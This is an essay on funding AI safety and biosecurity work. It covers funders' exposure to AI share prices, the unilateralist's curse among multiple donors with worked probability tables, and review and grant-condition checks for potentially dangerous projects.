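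Coefficient Giving has tried to distance itself from AI wealth. It invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and under a policy described in the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), it will immediately donate any shares it receives to that charity, which distributes mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will profit when one of these companies does well. This is a good solution because a malaria charity has no say over AI policy. However, the policy covers only Coefficient Giving's future investments, and not the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz and Tuna bought themselves, which are worth much more.

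### What if AI shares fall?

Giving shares to a foundation stops the donor from profiting personally, but the foundation's budget still rises and falls with the share price. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative" of their valuations, meaning that funding for it will grow when investors are excited about the companies and shrink when they aren't.

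Investors' enthusiasm wavered in the autumn of 2026. Pollard describes a volatile sector, with high borrowing costs and turmoil at Nvidia. Anthropic's shares dipped below their listing price soon after the company went public.

So far, the largest donors haven't retreated. On 30 November, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to global health programmes chosen by the charity evaluator GiveWell (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Anthropic's shares were back above their listing price by 4 December. The autumn's losses were therefore too small or too brief to test the field's finances. The pledge also doesn't guarantee any funding for AI safety.

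An earlier downturn did affect the same donors. In 2022, when technology shares were falling, Open Philanthropy allocated $350 million to GiveWell's recommendations after tentatively planning $500 million. GiveWell had other donors and a long list of programmes it could expand later. A 30% cut would have been harder for an AI safety institute that had signed a lease and hired staff expecting the full amount.

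A real crash would be much worse. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher. Both estimates are guesses. An 80% fall from the listing price would cut the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge to about $22 billion and shrink the gifts their employees have in mind by the same proportion. Many of those employees couldn't protect themselves by selling early because, as Pollard notes, they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring.

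Safety funders still have a reasonable argument for holding AI shares. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has shown that a foundation can sometimes do more good by investing in companies whose activities it opposes, because it then has the most money when those activities are growing fastest. AI shares would similarly give safety funders more money if the technology advanced quickly and less if it stalled, when they would have less to worry about. Someone Chen consulted made a similar point, suggesting that money would be worth less in a world where AI had crashed.

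But share prices can fall while the technology keeps advancing. High borrowing costs, for instance, can drive investors away from companies whose models are still improving. A price war between AI companies could make powerful systems cheaper and more widespread while ruining the shareholders who pay for safety research. In a crash, the companies might also cut their safety teams just as outside groups lost the funding to take over their work.

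Coefficient Giving's current strategy increases this risk in one respect. It is encouraging grantees to expand now, with higher salaries and bigger computing budgets, partly so that they can make good use of money from the new donors it expects. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with a grant of $68 million over three years, and Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two. Grants of that length would carry both groups through a few bad months. But if the new donors don't arrive before the grants run out, each group will be much larger and will have to ask the same funder for its next budget.

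## Why does a harmful project become likelier as funders multiply?

New donors would make AI safety groups less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but they would also give anyone with a dangerous idea more people to ask for money. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, and may be able to make transformative donations on their own. A project that every existing funder has rejected could then go ahead if just one new donor agreed to fund it.

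When several donors can each start a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, and that donor has probably overestimated its value. Harmful projects therefore go ahead more often than they would if one donor decided, even if every donor is careful and unselfish (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

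### How the curse works

Suppose N funders consider the same project and any one of them can pay for it. The project's true value to the world is V, which is negative if the project does harm. Nobody knows V, so each funder estimates it. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and its random error is independent of the other funders' errors. A funder pays if its estimate is above zero.

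Let F(x) be the probability that an error is at most x. A funder turns down a harmful project if its error is at most −V, which has probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, all N funders turn it down with probability F(−V)ᴺ. The chance that at least one approves is therefore 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

In the main example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. F(1) is 0.84, so a funder acting alone approves the project 16% of the time. With five funders, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The same formula gives the chances for a project that does twice as much harm.

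| Number of funders | Chance of approval, V = −1 | Chance of approval, V = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 90% |

The FTX Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors in 2022, though they didn't all see the same proposals.

The chance of approval depends on the size of the harm relative to the funders' errors. In the table, a project with a V of −2 has an 11% chance of finding a backer among five funders. If their errors were four times as large, as they might be in a field with poor feedback, the chance would be 84%. The curse is therefore stronger in a fragile field than in global health, even with the same number of funders.

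With five funders, the expected loss is greatest for moderately harmful projects. A project with a V of −0.1 finds a backer 95% of the time but does little damage, while one with a V of −3 would do far more but finds a backer less than 1% of the time. This is reassuring about the worst projects only if funders' errors follow a normal distribution, in which huge mistakes are extremely rare.

Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse. When bidders estimate an oil field's value correctly on average, the winner still tends to lose money, because the bidder who overestimates the value most wins. Among funders, the most optimistic of five overestimates a project by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of ten by 1.54, even if none of them is biased or reckless.

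### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1978, the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons. Morland figured out from public sources how a hydrogen bomb works, which every government that had the bomb had kept secret. The editors considered the risk that publishing would help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build one, but decided that the benefits were greater because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite.

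The US government sued, and in March 1979 a judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing the article. During the appeal, others published similar information and the government dropped the case. The magazine published the article that November. The order bound only the magazine and its writer, so it could not keep the information secret once someone else published it.

Bostrom and colleagues use this as a historical example of the curse, but it fits their model imperfectly. The governments had selfish reasons for secrecy, and the editors disagreed with them about politics at least as much as about the facts. It also isn't clear that publishing was a mistake. Even 37 years later, Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say.

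They consider the rabbits of Australia a clearer case. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but most may never have considered the idea, let alone rejected it. If so, Austin's mistake was ordinary carelessness, and consulting his neighbours might not have helped.

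### How many funders should have to agree?

Funders could agree to let a project go ahead only if enough of them approve. The table compares the possible rules for five funders, using a harmful project (V = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V = +1).

| Approvals needed | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | Almost 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 18% | 99.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 97% |
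| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

Requiring a second approval removes more than two-thirds of the risk and has almost no downside. A majority vote does better still. If all five must approve, each funder has a veto, and most good projects fail because the most pessimistic funder decides. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, though members often do so out of national interest rather than an honest mistake about the common good.

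A veto works much better if funders save it for serious harm. Suppose one approval is enough, but any of the five funders can block a project if they estimate its value at below −1. The harmful project then goes ahead 3% of the time and the good one 89% of the time. This rule stops as much harm as a majority vote, but it loses more good projects. Effective altruists have suggested giving each manager of a shared fund three vetoes a year, which would encourage managers to use them sparingly. However, a manager with unused vetoes near the end of the year might use them on projects that are merely disappointing.

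### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They describe three ways to do this.

Funders can share their information and reasoning before they decide. If the five funders in the example averaged their estimates, their errors would partly cancel out and they would approve the harmful project only about 1% of the time. Averaging works better than a majority vote because a vote counts only whether each estimate is above zero, not how far it is from zero.

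*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) gives new funders similar advice. If other people could have paid for a project, your money makes a difference only when none of them wanted to, and they may know something you don't. Stein-Perlman recommends asking them. He says that many of his points come from reasoning, not experience, but managers at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks, have seen the problem firsthand. Several donors told one manager that they had backed projects because they were confident the fund would and they could pay faster, but the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

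Asking other funders why they turned down an applicant doesn't always work. They may have done so because of a confidential complaint, or because the proposal contains dangerous information that they shouldn't repeat. Funders can also hear the same evidence and still disagree.

Funders who can't talk to each other can each raise the estimated value they require before approving a project. A funder about to approve a project should suppose that all the others have rejected it, and lower its estimate accordingly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for a case in which projects' true values vary around zero as much as the funders' errors do. A single funder should approve any project with an estimated value above zero. With two funders, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

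If all four use the higher threshold, the chance that at least one of them approves the project with a V of −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance for the project with a V of +1 falls only from almost 100% to 94%. But if just one of the four becomes more cautious, the harmful project still goes ahead 42% of the time. Real funders seldom know how many others are considering the same proposal, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can calculate the threshold in practice.

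Finally, funders can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. Almost any rule for deciding helps. Even if only the tallest of the five funders could approve projects, the harmful project would go ahead 16% of the time, the same as with a single funder. A majority vote is more sensible, and funders who can't hold one can try to imagine the result. They can also follow existing laws or customs, or agree to wait. In 1974, American biologists paused work on combining DNA from different organisms so that they could first discuss its safety, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference the following February.

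Holding a vote means deciding who should take part. A vote limited to people who could fund the project could be too favourable, because those who think such projects are dangerous may have chosen not to work in the field. Some donors might also want to vote but refuse to accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of including everyone the project would affect, but leave the question open. For research on a dangerous pathogen, that would mean most of humanity, and explaining the proposal to voters would reveal what the research was about.

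### How well does the model fit real funders?

Real funders often make the same mistakes because they read the same reports and consult the same experts. If half the variance in the five funders' errors comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one approves the harmful project falls from 58% to 41%, because the funders disagree less. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to 11%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse while also making its best remedy, requiring majority approval, less effective.

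The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible, but at first told nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Szilard had also feared a German bomb, so a vote among physicists who had fled Europe would probably have favoured starting work.

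If funders are more often wrong than right about a certain kind of project, deciding by majority vote makes a mistake more likely. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of approving a harmful project because they all trust the same mistaken theory. A majority of five then has an 84% chance of approving it. The foundations that funded population control in the 1950s and 1960s broadly agreed, so consulting more of them wouldn't have protected people in India.

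The model also assumes that one funder can pay for everything. Some effective altruists have argued that the curse doesn't apply to donations, because a donor can give a little or a lot and is as likely to give too little as too much. They are partly right, since a project that needs money from three donors to start has to win three approvals. But a provocative publicity campaign or a paper on a new weapon may cost so little that one donor is enough.

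A related effect can lead donors to waste money even when nothing they fund is harmful. Suppose everyone knows that one project does a unit of good per dollar, while 100 others do a tenth as much but are hard to judge. Most donors will overestimate at least one of the 100 so badly that they prefer it to the better project, and each donor may pick a different one.

In the model, funders refuse a project because they think it is harmful. Real funders mostly refuse because they have a better use for the money, and they tend to stop investigating once a proposal is clearly below their standard, often before they have thought much about harm. If 99 funders consider a project useless and one thinks it is excellent, that funder risks only its own money by going ahead. A new donor who treats every refusal as a warning of harm will turn down a lot of harmless projects. It's better to ask the other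 funders whether they thought the project would do harm or just wasn't worth the money.

Sometimes, though, the majority would have been wrong to stop someone. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against the leak. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) call it embarrassing that their principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

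"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that history may seem to favor mavericks because people remember the ones who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. It also suggests that earlier societies were far too deferential, so the curse may have helped by counteracting that deference. Scientists now win prizes for originality, which makes that correction less necessary. The case of AI safety is harder to judge because people in the field admire independent thinking, but many of them need money from the same funder. If that already makes them too deferential, a rule telling them to conform would make things worse.

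### One funder or many?

Grantmakers have cited the unilateralist's curse as a reason to keep funding concentrated among a few grantmakers. They also argue that a small group can share confidential information about applicants and develop better judgement than dozens of part-time donors. Critics reply that if the main funder wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant has nobody else to ask. Coefficient Giving has the most to lose from competition, but it partly agrees with the critics. It says that other funders can correct its blind spots and make new bets, and it often prefers advising donors on their own giving to pooling their money.

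In the model, a single funder approves 16% of harmful projects and 84% of good ones, while five funders acting separately approve 58% of harmful projects and almost all the good ones. If the harms and benefits are the same size, five funders do better than one whenever good proposals outnumber harmful ones by more than about 2.6 to one. Under these assumptions, the case for central funding depends on harmful proposals being common or doing much more harm than the others do good. That is easier to believe about engineered pathogens than about most other causes, and some grantmakers who want more funders elsewhere would make an exception for biosecurity and AI.

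Five funders who vote do better than either arrangement in most circumstances. Acting separately would beat a majority vote only if good proposals outnumbered harmful ones by about 18 to one. In Welsh and Rocque's count of crime prevention results, the ratio was about 10.5 to one, though nobody has a similar count for catastrophic risks. The calculation also leaves out the time voting takes. If hundreds of small projects have to wait, the delay could do more harm than the voting prevents.

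Funders are hard to count because organisations with different names may rely on the same judgement. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Coefficient Giving has given away around $1 billion of its global health money on GiveWell's advice. The essay therefore treats GiveWell more as an extension of Coefficient Giving than as a counterweight to it. A hundred new donors who all followed one adviser would also behave more like one funder than a hundred. They would be less exposed to the unilateralist's curse but unlikely to notice the adviser's mistakes.

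Some participants in the debate would centralise only the power to veto projects. Donors could then choose freely among projects that a central group had checked for serious harm. In one version, the group is a panel of three randomly chosen funders. If two had to approve, the panel would let through about 7% of projects with a V of −1 and 93% of those with a V of +1, with less work than a vote of all five funders. Critics reply that many funders would rather keep quiet than call a proposal harmful, because doing so takes more investigation than merely declining it and risks a public quarrel with the applicant.

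Another idea was a league of donors who could collectively veto each other's grants. Its proposer saw that a member could leave in order to make a vetoed grant, and suggested a cash deposit to discourage this. A league could also misuse its power. Bostrom and colleagues warned in 2013 that their principle might help already powerful groups coordinate. If the largest funders agreed not to support anything that a majority of them opposed, they could block investigations of themselves as well as dangerous research.

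A group of funders or a central fund can't bind donors outside it. Many rich people now interested in AI have never heard of the unilateralist's curse, and a well-connected applicant can ask them for money instead. Some effective altruists therefore want funders to tell applicants plainly when they think a project could do harm, and to offer them a call with a specialist in the risks. An applicant who is convinced of the danger will stop looking for money, however many donors there are.

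## What checks do funders use before and after a grant?

A funder that rejects a dangerous proposal may only send the applicant to another donor, so its checks do the most good when they change the project or convince the applicant to drop it. Most of these checks are customs, though psychologists have run experiments on a few, and doctors have long experience of stopping trials that harm patients. Nobody seems to have tested whether any check makes grants on catastrophic risks less harmful.

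Suppose a small research institute asks for $200,000 to write a public report on a new biological danger. Two of its biologists have noticed that a technique for improving vaccines might also help someone make a virus harder to treat, and they have found no published mention of this. The institute wants governments to restrict the technique and plans to seek wide press coverage when it launches the report.

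### Imagining the harm in advance

The applicant will explain that officials are meant to read the report and restrict the technique, which would make misuse harder. Evaluators call such a chain of steps a logic model. In 2015, Chris Bonell and colleagues, who evaluate public health programmes in Britain, proposed that planners also write a dark logic model, a step-by-step account of how their programme could cause harm.

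In one dark chain for the institute, newspapers repeat the report's most frightening sentence. Someone looking for a weapon then learns that the technique is worth studying and finds the method through the report's references. In another, vaccine researchers first hear of the report from a journalist, take it as an attack on their work and stop talking to biosecurity specialists. The funder can look for something to change at each link. For example, the institute could cut the references or brief the vaccine researchers before the launch.

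Bonell and colleagues recommended drawing on social theory, the record of similar programmes and people who know the place where the programme will run to build a dark logic model. They tried this on a youth programme in England that aimed, among other things, to reduce pregnancy among teenagers at risk of leaving school. An evaluation published in 2009 found that 16% of girls in the programme became pregnant, compared with 6% at similar youth projects elsewhere. The evaluators hadn't assigned anyone at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Bonell and colleagues argued that planners using a dark logic model could have foreseen that bringing high-risk teenagers together, and labelling them as high-risk, might backfire.

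They already knew what had gone wrong, though, which made the right causal chain much easier to find. Their example shows that planners could have imagined the harm, but not that they would have picked it out from a dozen other plausible stories. Writing a dark logic model takes a few days at most, so it may be worth doing even if it seldom helps.

A premortem is quicker. In this technique, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed, a team's leader announces that its plan has failed completely. Everyone spends a few minutes privately writing down why, then they take turns reading out their reasons. Klein described a session at a very large company where an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired. People can say such things without seeming disloyal because the leader has asked for them.

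Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Managers often repeat the figure, but it comes from experiments published in 1989, in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events and counted the reasons they gave. People gave more reasons when they were told the event had definitely happened or definitely would, and it mattered much less whether it was in the past or the future. The researchers didn't check whether the reasons were correct, which would have been impossible for imaginary events.

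A later experiment came closer to the institute's case. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who simply criticised it or listed its pros and cons. That could be useful because people are often overconfident about their plans, but the researchers didn't establish how much confidence this plan deserved.

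A standard premortem would also miss part of the danger, because participants start by imagining that the project failed. The institute's staff would imagine a report that nobody read. To find harm that could follow from success, the leader should tell them to imagine that every newspaper covered the report and ministers praised it, but two years later everyone involved regrets writing it.

### Asking outsiders whether the project is dangerous

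People inside the institute share its enthusiasm, so a funder will usually want outside opinions too. Reviewers normally score a proposal's quality. One reviewer may give it three out of ten because they expect the report to repeat what specialists know and change nothing, while another may give it the same score because they expect it to teach attackers what to look for. A funder who sees only the scores can't tell that the second reviewer was trying to warn of harm.

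80,000 Hours advises people to consult informed people in the field about a risky project and to drop it if a significant minority still expects it to do significant harm. It gives much less weight to people who merely think a project won't achieve much, especially if they haven't thought about it for long. It also suggests giving more weight to people who have judged similar cases well before, and to those convinced the harm would be serious. In effect, reviewers can veto a project only for serious harm, a rule that performs well in mathematical models of the unilateralist's curse. But 80,000 Hours doesn't say how large a significant minority is, so a funder with five reviewers should decide before reading their answers whether one objection is enough to stop a grant or whether it takes two.

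Reviewers may not agree even on questions simpler than whether a project is dangerous. In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues published a study in which 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US medical research agency NIH. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different ones. All the applications had eventually won funding, so there were fewer differences in quality for reviewers to agree on. The reviewers were also judging scientific merit, and they might agree more about danger. Still, a funder shouldn't treat one reviewer's opinion as proof that a project is safe or dangerous.

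It also matters whether the critic believes the criticism. Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against a plan regardless of their own view. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with real disagreement in experiments published in 2001, and found that groups came up with more and better solutions when the dissenter sincerely held the view. For the institute's report, a virologist who thinks publication is a mistake would probably be more useful to the funder than a junior member of staff asked to argue that position, though the staff member would be easier to find.

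Each added reviewer is one more person who knows about the danger, a risk the mirror life group accepted. A funder can reduce this risk by showing reviewers a version without the method and giving the full text only to those who need it.

### Checking for sensitive information

Most funders of biological research don't review it rigorously for misuse, according to the *International Bio Funders Compact* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The compact adds that philanthropies and investors often have few safeguards or none, even though they pay for a growing share of the research.

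In 2016, the virologist David Evans and a colleague in Canada assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was thought to be extinct, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. The DNA cost around $100,000, and a private drug company that wanted a safer vaccine paid for the work. Critics said the project made it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in 2018 after the journal's committee on dual-use research (research that can be used to protect or to harm) decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. By then the virus had existed for more than a year, so the committee could only decide whether the paper should be published.

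Some public and charitable funders check for risks earlier, when researchers apply. In 2005, two British research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, added a question about misuse to their application forms. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026), which Coefficient Giving paid for, gives funders a fuller procedure. Under it, funders quickly screen each proposal, then assess in detail those that could involve agents or methods capable of large-scale harm, as NTI's *Integrating Biosafety & Biosecurity into Funding Decisions* explains.

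NTI recommends this review only for proposals that scientific reviewers have already found to be of high value, according to HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders*. This saves specialists' time, but if the institute's proposal is badly written, the funder will reject it on quality without considering the danger. The institute will then improve the writing and apply elsewhere without anyone having warned it. If a proposal's main product is public information, a specialist should take a quick look at it before the scientific review.

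That specialist would want to know who could use the report and whether the institute could achieve its aim with less publicity. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) recommends comparing a proposal with safer ways of meeting the same need, and with not funding it at all. The obvious alternative here is a private briefing for health officials and the few laboratories that use the technique. The funder could also pay for the public report on condition that someone outside the institute approves the final text. The Compact similarly suggests a clause in the grant agreement that lets funders review data and publications for dangerous information.

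### When several funders see the same application

The International Bio Funders Compact is a public pledge by funders to review proposals for biological risks before funding them, check afterwards that researchers follow good practice, write a plan for doing both, put a named person or team in charge, and share what they learn with other funders. NTI launched it in June 2024 with CEPI, a coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases. CEPI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) lists CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and the philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio as founding signatories.

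NTI still lists only those three signatories. Several much larger funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, attended a meeting NTI held in October 2024, but are not on the list. NTI held a second meeting in May 2025. Each signatory can fit its plan to its own mission and needs, and most of the detailed measures in the Compact are examples, so two funders could both keep the pledge while doing quite different things.

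The review that the Compact suggests might not cover the institute's report. It applies to proposals that involve highly transmissible and virulent agents or could generate them, and the institute plans no laboratory work. A careful funder would review the report anyway, since the Compact also mentions information hazards. If the funder finds the report too dangerous, it can decline to fund it but can't stop another signatory from doing so. It can warn the others, because the Compact suggests, but doesn't require, that funders share records of research they have chosen not to fund. That may be the Compact's most useful suggestion for dealing with the unilateralist's curse.

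Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgements of several evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. For every organisation, each recommender draws a curve showing how much good another dollar would do, depending on how much the organisation has already received. A computer then simulates the recommenders taking turns giving money to whatever they value most. In the 2023 round, the recommenders voted on which topics to discuss first, discussed the results, and changed their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders decided how much to rely on each recommender and could adjust the final amounts.

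The simulation doesn't average the curves. This means the method isn't supported by the large body of forecasting research that found the average of several independent estimates is usually more accurate than a typical individual's. If one recommender loves the institute's report and another thinks it would help terrorists, the first can still give it money. To prevent that, the second has to win the argument in the meeting or persuade a funder to step in.

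Recommenders also have little time to notice a danger. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes his fourth round as a recommender, in 2026, when the nominal commitment was 30 hours for over 200 applications, or less than nine minutes each. He spent longer, and recommenders don't have to evaluate every application in depth, but he still thought the process was clearly breaking down. A biological hazard hidden in one of 200 applications, most of them about AI, would be easy to miss.

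Habryka's Lightcone Commons uses much the same method and is open to any donor. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and another AI safety fund. Funders can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets, up to the amount at which one of them would stop funding it.

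Suppose three funders see the institute's application. Funder A has $2 million and wants to pay for the whole report. Funder B has $1 million and would contribute up to $60,000. Funder C has $10 million and thinks the report is dangerous.

| What happens | A pays | B pays | The institute gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| C persuades nobody | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| C persuades B | $200,000 | Nothing | $200,000 |
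| C persuades A | Nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| C persuades both | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

C has more than three times as much money as the other two combined, yet it can stop the report only by changing both their minds. Habryka deliberately provides no way for one funder to block another's grant, because he wants people who strongly disagree to be able to criticise one another's plans and still share the cost of projects they both like. That aim is reasonable for controversial but harmless projects, but the lack of a veto leaves little protection against a cheap and dangerous one. Habryka's nonprofit can refuse to process a grant through its own legal entities, but the donor can then pay the institute directly.

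In some ways the platform makes funders more likely to hear objections. They can read almost all the evaluations and watch recorded debates between evaluators before they commit any money. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund also appear on the platform, which allows more people to spot problems but also more people to decide to fund a project.

The way evaluators are paid discourages objections. An evaluator receives 2% of the money that goes out on their recommendation, which would be $4,000 if one evaluator directed the whole $200,000 to the institute. Someone who spends a week showing that the report is dangerous earns nothing. Good judgement may still earn an evaluator more in the long run, since funders can send more money through someone who has warned them well. But evaluators don't have to read every application or talk to one another, and Mowshowitz planned to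 leave out anything outside his main interests. If only one evaluator understands viruses, that person might never read the institute's application.

Lightcone Commons also shows applications to its funders, evaluators and direct grantors by default, according to its *Apply for funding*. Direct grantors use a budget from a funder to make their own grants between rounds, and the funder can let them do so without review. Habryka asks new funders to treat applications as sensitive, and evaluators can restrict who sees their comments. Even so, the institute should leave the technique out of its application. Applicants can rewrite proposals after submitting them, so anyone who checks a proposal for danger early in a round should check it again at the end.

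Lightcone Commons has decided its first round and published a report on the grants. Donors can learn from a list of grants what the evaluators liked. To judge how the platform handles potentially harmful projects, they would also need to know which projects drew a serious objection and what happened next.

Donors can avoid these separate decisions by pooling their money. The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a joint fund, chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications in its first open call and gave them $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Applicants rejected by a joint fund have fewer donors left to ask. However, when a fund rejects about 98% of applicants, other donors can learn almost nothing from a rejection about whether the project is dangerous.

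### Writing the checks into the grant

A funder that still likes the institute's $200,000 proposal could first give $25,000 for a private draft, show the draft to outside readers, and pay the rest only if they agree that a public version would be safe. If they don't, the institute can brief officials instead.

There is some evidence that small first grants are good value. In a study published in 2017, the economist Sabrina Howell compared energy start-ups that narrowly won a grant from the US Department of Energy with those that narrowly missed out. First-stage grants of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, while second-stage grants of about $1 million made little difference. But Howell was measuring commercial success. When an idea is dangerous, even the first grant creates a risk, because it pays someone to write the dangerous document.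 The funder needs to agree beforehand on who may hold copies and what happens to them if it declines to fund the next stage.

A funder can also make part of a large grant conditional, as Coefficient Giving did with its 2026 grant to Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million, almost a third of the total, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

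Those conditions guard against giving a new organisation more than it can use, which is a risk for a group that intends to grow quickly. They wouldn't detect the harm if a group hired excellent people and then made AI more capable. Resolution mentions no condition about harm, although the full agreement may include some. It does say that it won't do large training runs, and a funder could write that limit into a contract.

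The size of a grant's unconditional part affects whether a funder can realistically withhold the rest. Coefficient Giving is currently Resolution's only funder, so if most of the money were conditional, refusing to pay it could close the group, and a funder would be tempted to overlook a missed condition. With $108 million guaranteed, Resolution could carry on without the rest, which makes a refusal more plausible.

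Coefficient Giving and Resolution went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. That is quick for $160 million, but it is enough time for a premortem, which takes an afternoon, and for several outside reviewers. Funders who say they are moving too fast for such checks have usually chosen not to make time for them.

A grant condition works best when both sides can tell whether the grantee has met it. Requiring that a report "must not be harmful" would lead to arguments about what counts as harmful. The funder could instead require that two named virologists read an institute's final text and that the institute remove anything either of them considers a usable instruction. The institute may reasonably worry that the funder will use the clause to censor conclusions it dislikes, so the clause should cover only instructions and leave the final decision to the virologists.

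A funder can also pay people who think its whole strategy is wrong. Berger and Oehlsen describe an Open Philanthropy contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk. The top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking at the time. Rewarding a critic is good evidence that a funder wants to hear criticism. The evidence would be stronger if the funder also said which grants it made differently afterwards, because awarding a prize is much easier than changing strategy.

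### After the money has gone out

Medicine has the best-tested method of stopping something harmful. In the late 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to heart attack survivors, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats lead to sudden death. Researchers in the United States then ran a large trial while an independent committee watched the results. In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Of the 755 patients taking them, 63 had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

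The committee had a comparison group, an outcome nobody could dispute, and members with no stake in the drugs. A funder of AI policy or pandemic prevention generally lacks a comparison group and a clear outcome, but it can still appoint someone independent and decide in advance which events would make it stop funding.

A stopping rule can fail when the funder depends on the grantee to report the result that triggers it. NIH funded research on bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that paid for some of the work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Under the grant, if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH immediately. In October 2021, NIH told Congress that one modified virus had made mice sicker than the original did and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away. EcoHealth replied that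 it had described the result in a 2018 progress report. NIH also said that the viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have turned into it.

NIH did not monitor the grant closely, whoever is right about the 2018 report. EcoHealth submitted its fifth-year report almost two years late, and government auditors found in 2023 that NIH had not followed up in time. The grant's precise rule was little use when nobody was reading the reports that would have triggered it. NTI's Compact suggests more active monitoring, with laboratory inspections, audits of procedures and regular reviews of research plans. It also suggests agreements that require grantees to report accidents, near misses and changes of plan, and that let funders suspend or end the grant after a major violation.

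None of this would help much once people had read the institute's report, so the funder's last real chance to stop is before the launch. Afterwards, the funder can watch which parts journalists repeat. If they focus on the technique, it can cancel the planned interviews and decline to pay for a sequel.

Some organisations publish their mistakes. GiveWell has kept a public list since its early years. 80,000 Hours admits that early on it hired too quickly, promoted itself before it had a service people clearly wanted, and tried to do too many things at once. It thinks most of these errors slowed it down without doing permanent harm to the field. Such lists help newcomers avoid the same errors, but organisations choose what to include and can't list harm they haven't noticed.

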